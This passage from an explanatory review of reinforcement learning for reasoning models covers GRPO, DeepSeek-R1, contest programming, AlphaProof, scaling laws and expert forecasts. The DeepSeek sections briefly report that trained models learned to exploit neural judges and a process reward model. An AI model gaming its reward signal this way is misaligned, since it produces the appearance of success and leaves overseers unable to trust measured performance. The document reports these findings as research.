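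*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value network. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a question four times, and only one answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would get only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore count the most. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the group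 teaches the model nothing.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including tokens in useless detours within a correct solution. It relies on large numbers of answers to average this out. It is otherwise close to PPO, with a clipped objective and a KL penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. GRPO was designed to save memory and computation, and nothing in it is specific to mathematics.

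The value network does not rule out PPO either. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's advantage estimator used the usual λ = 0.95, but nearly matched it with λ = 1. A λ of 0.95 relies heavily on the value network's predictions. It worked for OpenAI Five, perhaps because gold and towers predict the winner of a Dota game better than half a solution predicts its final answer.

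### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A peer-reviewed account appeared in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). An earlier version, R1-Zero, is more revealing because it went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without first imitating examples of good reasoning.

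The reward had two equally weighted parts. One checked whether the final answer was correct or whether a program passed its tests. The other checked whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided neural networks for judging the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

At each step of training, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Part of the improvement came late, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens.

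R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It had learned to use extra computation, like the Sokoban agent that walked in circles while its plan improved. The final R1 model used fewer than 100 tokens for a sum like 1 + 1 and over 18,000 for the hardest competition problems. Sampling more answers from a model without this training helped far less. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score of OpenAI's GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

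R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within an answer and was often hard to read. To produce R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, further rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table compares both versions with DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same pretrained model but had more conventional training afterwards:

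| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high school olympiad, 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| Following precise instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Win rate in general conversation | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The simple reward didn't produce a good general assistant, but it was enough for competition mathematics, where the additional training made little difference on one test and lowered the score on the other. DeepSeek took these measurements itself, but it released the models, so others can repeat the tests. R1 also solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, which took place after its release, so it can't simply have memorised those answers.

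The result depended on the pretrained model, and not only on its size. DeepSeek first tried GRPO on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The models' answers became longer but also more repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. However, a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained specifically for mathematics reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version.

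DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain its large model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have picked up their style of reasoning indirectly. The smaller experiment helps address this concern, because its 7-billion-parameter model came out in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and still learned to reason at greater length.

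### What DeepSeek tried first

DeepSeek also tried two of the specialised methods. One was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the result, which should make credit assignment easier, as rewards for gold and towers did in Dota. But steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and judging whether a step was correct was harder still. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. The policy also learned to exploit the scoring network, which then needed retraining. DeepSeek still found such models useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation during large-scale training.

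The other method DeepSeek tried was Monte Carlo tree search. It had the model divide its answers into parts, used a value network to guide the search through possible continuations, and trained both the model and the value network on the solutions found, as AlphaZero does. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, whereas text can continue in an enormous number of ways. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, but the model then got stuck on poor solutions. DeepSeek also couldn't train a value network accurate enough for the search and the model to keep improving each other. Search did improve the trained model's answers when it used a value network trained in advance.

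*DeepSeek-R1* says that these failures don't show that either method is incapable of producing a good reasoning model. Its descriptions of them give no scores or computing budgets, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons in poker-like games. They explain why DeepSeek settled on rewarding only the result, and R1-Zero shows that neither method was necessary for its improvement.

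### Programming contests

Programming allows a more direct comparison between a general model and a hand-designed system. AlphaCode, which DeepMind built for programming contests, generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and used a hand-designed procedure to choose ten to submit. OpenAI used a similar approach for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares OpenAI's approach with a later model.

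OpenAI started with o1, a general model that it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It gave the model more reinforcement learning on programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. People then designed a procedure for the contest:

1. Divide each problem into the subtasks that earn separate points, and generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Run the programs on 256 inputs written by the model, and group those that produce identical outputs.
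3. Rank the groups using a learned score and the programs' test results, with weights tuned on earlier olympiads.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks and moving on whenever one is solved.

The later model, o3, had no such procedure. OpenAI gave it each whole problem, generated 1,024 answers and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360:

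| System | How OpenAI chose the programs | Submissions per problem | Conditions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | Estimate for comparison | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-designed procedure | 50 | Live, in the ten hours allowed | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | Contest limit removed | 362 |
| o3 | Longest computation | 50 | Tested after the contest | 396 |

o1-ioi could solve enough subtasks for a gold medal but couldn't identify its best programs within 50 attempts. The hand-designed procedure for choosing which programs to submit helped, but most of the shortfall remained. OpenAI found that o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program and compared its results with those of its faster solution on small inputs.

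OpenAI also simulated contests from the website Codeforces, where o1 had a rating of 1,673. The extra training on programming raised this to 1,807, and the full hand-designed procedure raised it to 2,214, a gain about three times as large. An early version of o3 reached 2,724 without the procedure, better than 99.8% of human competitors.

OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning alone was enough for the best results. The scores support the narrower claim that a stronger general model no longer needed the hand-designed procedure. They don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI doesn't describe the other differences between o1 and o3, and the version of o3 in the olympiad test had newer training data. OpenAI says it checked that this data didn't include the olympiad problems. It doesn't report testing o3 with the hand-designed procedure, which might have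 raised its score further.

Some evidence suggests that such procedures remain useful. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, combined similar grouping, ranking and submission rules with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. They report a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad problems. Hand-designed procedures can therefore partly make up for a weaker model, even if stronger models don't need them.

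### From formal proofs to ordinary language

Programs can be tested and AIME answers are single numbers, but proofs are harder to check, so DeepSeek left them out of R1's mathematics training. Google DeepMind addressed this problem by using Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify a whole proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting system, AlphaProof.

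AlphaProof treats a proof as a game. The position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a short command that transforms them. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which encourages short proofs. When a proof splits into separate parts, the return is that of the longest part. If two parts need three and five more tactics, for example, the return is −5 rather than −8.

A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explores the possibilities. The search had to be adapted because a chess player needs to find only one good move, whereas when a proof splits into parts, every part must be proved.

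The training set-up was just as specialised. The network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. There were far too few formal problems for reinforcement learning, so a language model translated about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. A bad translation was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

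For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before trying again. This raised its solve rate on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 15 percentage points compared with 12 hours of search on one of Google's AI chips. But this method could take hundreds of chip-days per problem.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the contest's hardest problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that together they had reached the standard of a silver medallist. People first translated the problems into Lean, and the computation took days, whereas human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

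A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general language model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI asked former medallists to grade its own, so Google DeepMind's claim has stronger independent support. However, Google DeepMind had tailored part of its model's set-up to mathematics, giving it extra reinforcement learning on proofs, a collection of good solutions and some general advice about olympiad problems.

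The two contests had different problems, so a one-point difference in score means little, but the change in method is clearer. In 2024, Google DeepMind needed one specialised system for geometry, another for everything else, and people to translate the problems, whereas in 2025 it used a version of its ordinary language model. This is stronger evidence than most of the game results that general systems can replace specialised ones, because the same company had built a leading specialised system and had good reason to keep using it if it worked better.

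By 2026, general models had moved well beyond school competitions. In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians had had little time to check them. General models now do much of the work of finding proofs, but a reliable checker such as Lean is still needed because a convincing argument in ordinary language can be wrong.

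### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

An obvious objection is that these models learned to reason during pretraining, and reinforcement learning only taught them to do it more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

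$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A pretrained model might solve each of 100 problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve each of 60 of them 90% of the time and never solve the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful when it has only one attempt, but it can solve fewer of the problems when given many. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts.

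In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell. The original model could also solve almost all the 2024 AIME problems that a trained model could solve. It also gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. The researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems to check. Leaving aside one unclear case, the original model had produced at least one valid argument for five of six such AIME problems. The programming results are harder to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass all its tests.

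Yue and colleagues also compared six learning rules, including PPO and GRPO. They measured how far each trained model's single-attempt accuracy fell short of the original model's accuracy over 256 attempts. The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. The choice of standard learning rule therefore made little difference, and all six left much room for improvement.

By contrast, a small model trained to imitate R1's solutions solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts, so it had learned something new from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise reports that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME when trained to imitate R1, and 47.0% when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. These results don't show whether R1's methods came from reinforcement learning or from the much larger pretrained model it started with.

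The main limitation is scale, since most of the models Yue and colleagues tested had between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. When they increased the number of answers per question from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better over many attempts, but still worse than the original model. They left open whether much more training would close the gap.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA replied with *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and repeatedly reset the reference model so that the KL penalty wouldn't limit the model's progress. They report that the trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest where the original model was weakest. *Curriculum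 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities.

These results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning can never add an ability, but they are weaker evidence about how much it usually adds. The model in *ProRL* had already learned to imitate R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Whether an ability is new is also a matter of degree, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small. Policy gradients always work by raising the probability of actions the policy could already take. Even so, sampling a thousand games from the untrained Dota network could not have produced professional play.

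A language model trained with GRPO needs an occasional success to learn from, like the robot that had to make ten correct moves in a row. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer about 15% of the time. Pretraining makes such successes common enough that reinforcement learning needs much less exploration, as human videos did for OpenAI's Minecraft agent. R1-Zero is strong evidence that a simple reward can greatly improve a model that already succeeds sometimes. It is weaker evidence than OpenAI Five or the Generals.io agent about learning a difficult task from scratch.

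### Self-play for software agents

A language model can run out of useful problems as it improves, because problems it always solves provide no training signal. Self-play supplied Dota agents with ever stronger opponents, but repairing software has no natural opponent. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) created one in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* by having the same model both create and fix bugs. The model first inserts a bug into a real program and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. It then receives the missing tests and has to repair the program.

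If $s$ is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for creating a valid bug is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 1.8s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

and an invalid bug earns −1. A bug that one attempt in eight can repair earns 0.775, while one that half the attempts can repair earns only 0.1. The model therefore learns to create bugs that are difficult but not impossible. Failed repairs can also become new bugs for it to solve.

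The self-play model scored 10.4 percentage points higher than the original model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 7.8 points higher on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it also scored higher than a model that used the same settings and software but learned from problem descriptions and tests prepared by people. The benchmarks were a fair test of whether the skill transfers, because they describe problems in ordinary language and the self-play model had trained only on tests.

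The agents still depended on human design. When simply told to create bugs, the model settled on trivial one-line changes that taught it little. Wei and colleagues got better results by telling it to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes, and they wrote checks to reject invalid bugs. Continuing to create new bugs also worked better than training only on bugs saved from earlier rounds. As in hide-and-seek, changing the challenge helped, but only in a set-up that allowed interesting challenges.

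### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

The interface can matter as much for language models as it did for game-playing agents. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but at release the leading models all scored under 1%.

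A language model needs a harness to play, meaning the software that shows it the state of the game, carries out its actions and manages the record of what has happened so far. That record soon becomes long, and a model that loses track of an early experiment may have to repeat it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported results from September with two harnesses:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
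|---|---|
| The foundation's standard harness | 62.7% |
| A harness with OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

Both scores date from the same day, so the 37-point difference does not reflect progress over time. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparison with other companies' models, such as Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in July. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what the model can do with software suited to it.

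Managing a long record is useful in many tasks, so OpenAI's harness isn't necessarily a specialised method for puzzles. It still does work that a different design might leave to the network, as the Generals.io program did by storing a map of everything its agent had seen. Neither score shows how much of Astra's ability came from reinforcement learning. But a test with only the standard harness would have suggested that the model could not solve more than a third of the benchmark, when most of what it lacked was a better way to track its experiments.

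## What the record implies about scaling and expert judgement

OpenAI Five and R1-Zero both relied on standard methods and a lot of computation. If researchers could predict what more computation will achieve, they would know in advance when a task needs a special method. They can make such predictions to some extent for tasks an agent has already started to learn, but not for new ones.

### Intrinsic performance

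A language model's prediction error on text falls smoothly as training compute grows, so researchers can fit a curve to small runs and extend it to larger ones. Game scores are less regular. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) points out that scoring 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but scoring 15 or 20 takes little more skill.

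They therefore measured performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train a network of any size in the same family to the same average score. Suppose it takes at least 100 units of compute to reach a score of 10 and at least 130 to reach 20. An agent that scores 20 then has an intrinsic performance of 130, only 30% higher than that of an agent that scores 10.

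On this scale, PPO and a close relative followed a regular pattern:

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{a}{N^{p}} + \frac{b}{E^{q}}$$

Here $I$ is intrinsic performance, $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $E$ is the number of steps of experience. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to each task. The first term on the right is large when the network is too small, and the second is large when it has too little experience. If one term is much larger than the other, reducing the smaller one hardly helps.

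The pattern held in three simple video games, in one-against-one Dota, and in a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. In the digit task, Hilton and colleagues lengthened the horizon by making the algorithm credit each reward to earlier actions as well. Beyond short horizons, the amount of experience needed grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. This growth is much slower than in the earlier example, where a task 100 times longer needed 10,000 times the experience. That example had one important decision per attempt, whereas the digit task offered something to learn at every step. The digit task also required no exploration, so the result shows only that delayed credit need not be a barrier by itself.

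The constants differed between tasks. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota as on the digit task with the shortest horizon.

### Ceilings and speed

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for similar regularities in language models trained on mathematics. They measured the share of correct answers on problems held out from training. This share can't exceed 100%, so they fitted a curve that flattens:

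$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $R_C$ is the score after compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose two methods both start at 0.20 and have $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway there after 1,000 hours of GPU time. The second has a ceiling of 0.60 but takes 3,000 hours to get halfway.

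| GPU-hours | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

A researcher who could afford only 1,000 hours would choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this, and used over 400,000 GPU-hours to work out which choices changed the ceiling:

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Larger language model | Higher ceiling |
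| Longer answers | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer versions of the clipped objective | Higher ceiling |
| Less idle time between writing answers and learning from them | Much faster, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of rescaling the advantages | Little difference |

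Some of these effects depended on the rest of the system. The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed, even with the older objective or the less precise arithmetic. In a separate test, dropping problems the model had mastered raised the ceiling, which is not quite consistent with the paper's summary that the choice of training problems mainly affects speed.

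In ScaleRL's largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. The recipe used existing techniques, none of them designed for mathematics, so a generic method was enough for steady improvement. Standard methods still differ in the performance ceiling they reach, though Yue and colleagues had found little difference between six of them, perhaps because these differences become clear only in long runs.

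The starting model also mattered. A larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower prediction error after pretraining did better after reinforcement learning.

### Why a steady curve says little about a new task

The most recent study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), tested its predictions on much larger training runs. The researchers trained agents with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, on StarPilot and on Craftax, a harder game in the style of Crafter. They replaced raw scores with Elo ratings. Because both games are single-player, they had two agents play the same set of levels and counted the one with the higher score on each level as its winner.

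Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, roughly half the gain that Jones found in Hex. At ten times the compute used to fit the curves, their predictions were within 45 points of the best result. At a hundred times, they were about 80 points too high in both games, which is still fairly accurate. Predictions based on raw scores were much worse. The largest Craftax run scored 54.0%, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, although it used 135 billion steps of experience and the earlier agent used 4 billion.

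The overall trend was smooth, but in Craftax a larger network beat a smaller one at a low compute budget, lost to it with three times as much compute, and won again with ten times as much. Zheng and colleagues suspect this happened because the agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting once they discovered the dungeon. If so, the new skill could reuse capacity that the old one no longer needed, and the smaller network did better because it saw more data for the same compute. They conclude that a single scaling law may not apply to every environment.

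A more basic limitation is that researchers can fit a curve only after learning has begun. Khatri and colleagues omit roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits, and Hilton and colleagues also exclude the start of training. If a robot has never completed its ten correct moves, there is no trend to extend. Plain PPO's low scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* didn't show whether more compute would help. Intrinsic performance doesn't solve this, since it is defined only for scores that some network has already reached.

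Progress on one task may not carry over even to a similar one. When Khatri and colleagues trained models with small batches, the models kept improving on held-out problems from the training collection but stagnated on other tests. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for language models in general. Overall prediction error can fall smoothly while performance improves on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few.

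It is therefore reasonable to extrapolate by a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred in compute once small runs show steady progress. But nobody can use a curve from Dota to predict whether an agent will start learning an unrelated game, or how much compute it would need.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known general argument for relying on compute is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), published nine months after OpenAI announced its Dota result. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that exploit computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. He says researchers tend to design for the computers they have, but computation becomes far cheaper in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Built-in knowledge helps at first but later hinders progress. His examples include Go, speech recognition, computer vision and chess, in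 which deep search defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Sutton's general methods include search as well as learning, so AlphaZero's tree search supports his argument, even though it is a specialised method in the sense used here. Sutton also co-created the options framework for hierarchical learning. This is consistent with his essay, because he objects there to building in what people have discovered, not to helping agents make their own discoveries. An agent that learns its own options fits his advice better than one whose designers wrote a reward for each option, as in NetHack.

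Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" lists multiple agents and symmetries among the things researchers should stop building into AI systems. The results on teamwork partly support this view. Ordinary PPO did about as well as value decomposition in many StarCraft battles, and in Hanabi it largely matched methods designed to prevent agents from developing private codes. But in Yokai, the more promising approach was Other-Play, which builds in symmetries.

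Sutton's claim is hard to refute because it concerns the long run, and a specialised method that is ahead today might always be overtaken later. Generals.io is a small example of the pattern he describes. The average advantage from shaped rewards there shrank with more training, though it didn't disappear.

Irpan reached a more modest conclusion in 2018. He had thought hardware and software contributed about equally to progress in AI, and after the Dota result he leaned towards 60–40 in favour of hardware. He gave no way of measuring the split, so the numbers mainly show that one result changed his mind a little. He also argued that researchers might choose scale even if hierarchy is promising, because research on hierarchy is risky and may remain stuck on small problems, while faster training helps almost any project.

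### OpenAI's hypothesis

In OpenAI's 2019 Dota paper, Berner and colleagues hypothesise more specifically that their methods can solve any two-team, continuous, zero-sum environment that computers can simulate in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances.

These conditions remove several of the difficulties discussed so far. Self-play provides opponents of the right strength, a win for one side is always a loss for the other, and simulation makes experience cheap. *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hanabi and *Minecraft* are outside the hypothesis, so PPO's failures there don't count against it. The closest tests are these:

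| Game | Does it meet the conditions? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | Yes | Beat the world champions, with 17 of 117 heroes |
| Hide-and-seek | Yes | Learned six successive strategies, with no human opponents for comparison |
| StarCraft II | Yes | Reached Grandmaster, but with human games and a league |
| Generals.io | Except that play is turn-based on a grid | PPO finished first on the public ladder |
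| Stratego | Except that play is turn-based on a board | Beat the best human player, with a modified policy gradient and search |

These results are encouraging, but they don't establish the hypothesis even for Dota. The system didn't reach professional level with 25 heroes, and it never learned to use items that let one player control several units, because OpenAI removed those items from the game.

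The hypothesis's wording is also open to interpretation. "Solve" could mean beating champions or being nearly impossible to exploit, which is a much higher standard. OpenAI's "methods" included rewards and scripts written by people who knew Dota, and a new game would need its own rewards and scripts. The hypothesis sets no limit on compute, so its supporters could blame any failure on insufficient scale. A testable version would specify the compute budget, the amount of shaping and the standard of play.

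### Does human design disappear?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton's essay in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved rather than disappeared. In image recognition, for example, people design convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, which would take far more computation to learn from scratch. People also assemble the training data and choose the training procedure, which Brooks argues is another way of building in knowledge.

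Many of the systems in earlier sections support him. People chose the rewards in Dota, the randomised properties of simulated robots and the story events that earned rewards in *Pokémon Red*. But moving the work can also reduce it, because designers can reuse a good general method that took ingenuity to create. OpenAI used the same training software for Dota and for a robot hand, and AlphaZero used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for one.

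Brooks also argued that a fair comparison must include the cost of data, computers and energy. He estimated that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain uses 20. He worried that only very large companies could afford to train such systems, and that chips were no longer improving as quickly as Sutton assumed. These are good reasons to doubt that scale is always the cheapest solution, but costs can also fall for reasons other than better chips. Ataraxos was far cheaper to train than DeepNash, partly because of better algorithms and a faster simulator.

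The amount of experience needed remains a weakness. Hilton and colleagues roughly estimate that even an infinitely large network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same standard in one-against-one Dota. For StarPilot the ratio is about 10,000, though that comparison is less fair because people already know how to recognise objects. Hilton and colleagues expect pretraining to reduce these ratios.

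Whether the ratio matters depends on what experience costs. If one step of the simulator costs as much as running a network with $N_e$ weights, the total cost of training is proportional to

$$(N + N_e)\,E$$

With a network of 1 million weights and a simulator equivalent to 100,000 weights, the simulator adds only 10% to the computation. On a real robot, $N_e$ is effectively enormous, so reducing experience matters much more than reducing computation. A method can therefore need too much experience to be practical for robots and still be a sensible choice for games.

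### Missing failures and weak baselines

A list of successes can make generic methods look more reliable than they are, because teams are more likely to publish successes than failures. Nobody knows how many large PPO runs have failed without being reported. Comparisons that report every task in a collection are therefore more trustworthy. The original PPO paper did this for 49 Atari games, where PPO's record was respectable but far from perfect.

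Weak baselines create the opposite error. If researchers expect a standard method to fail, they have little reason to spend weeks tuning it, and its poor result then seems to confirm their expectation. Irpan noticed that the winning entries in OpenAI's 2018 Retro Contest were tuned versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and Rainbow DQN. Better settings also changed PPO's reputation in team games and games with hidden information.

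Careful tuning also improved QMIX, so it doesn't always favour the generic method. Equal tuning isn't enough to settle which method is better, because Khatri and colleagues found that the best method at a small compute budget can be worse at a large one. Anyone who claims that a special method is necessary should therefore report how much compute the standard method received and whether it was still improving when training stopped.

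### Surprise and scored forecasts

The Dota result is weak evidence that experts underestimate simple methods, because OpenAI described its researchers' expectations only after the result, and people's memories of what they expected are unreliable. Expert judgement is also hard to assess because someone can be roughly right about when a machine will master a game and wrong about how. In a 2018 post, Irpan wrote that the result had come slightly earlier than he expected, though he wasn't sure when he had expected it, but he was surprised that PPO had been enough.

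Dated forecasts are mostly about when a result will be achieved. Later in the same post, Irpan gave OpenAI about a 50% chance of beating a professional team at The International that August, and OpenAI lost both games. The policy researcher Miles Brundage published and scored his own predictions. He gave a 60% chance that a program using deep learning would finish in the top three of an annual StarCraft competition, and the best one came fourth. A handful of predictions like these is weak evidence about anyone's judgement.

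The largest early collection is a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* It asked when AI would reach various milestones, several of them in games:

| Milestone | Year by which respondents gave a 50% chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 or 2033, depending on how the answers are combined | Agent57 in 2020, with novelty bonuses |
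| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, with regret minimisation and search |
| Beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | Missed |

The two Atari dates come from *Atari early*, a review of the survey's early results, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Atari came early by either date, poker came on time and Angry Birds was late, so these three cases show no consistent bias. The survey also included StarCraft II, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes this milestone as requiring a program to learn from video of the screen and win at least half its games against the best players. AlphaStar received information about units directly from the game, so its success doesn't settle whether the milestone has been met.

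Larger samples give a similar impression. *Forecasting AI Progress* calculates that the 2016 respondents expected 3.92 milestones to be met by the start of 2022, and two had been. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the test was easy to pass because any count from one to seven would have been consistent with the forecasts.

Patrick Levermore (2023) scored the survey's shorter-term forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21, only a little better than always saying 50%. They showed no obvious lean towards optimism or pessimism, since their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29). Levermore warns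 that some of his judgements about which milestones had occurred were subjective, and that accuracy on these questions may not predict accuracy on longer-term ones.

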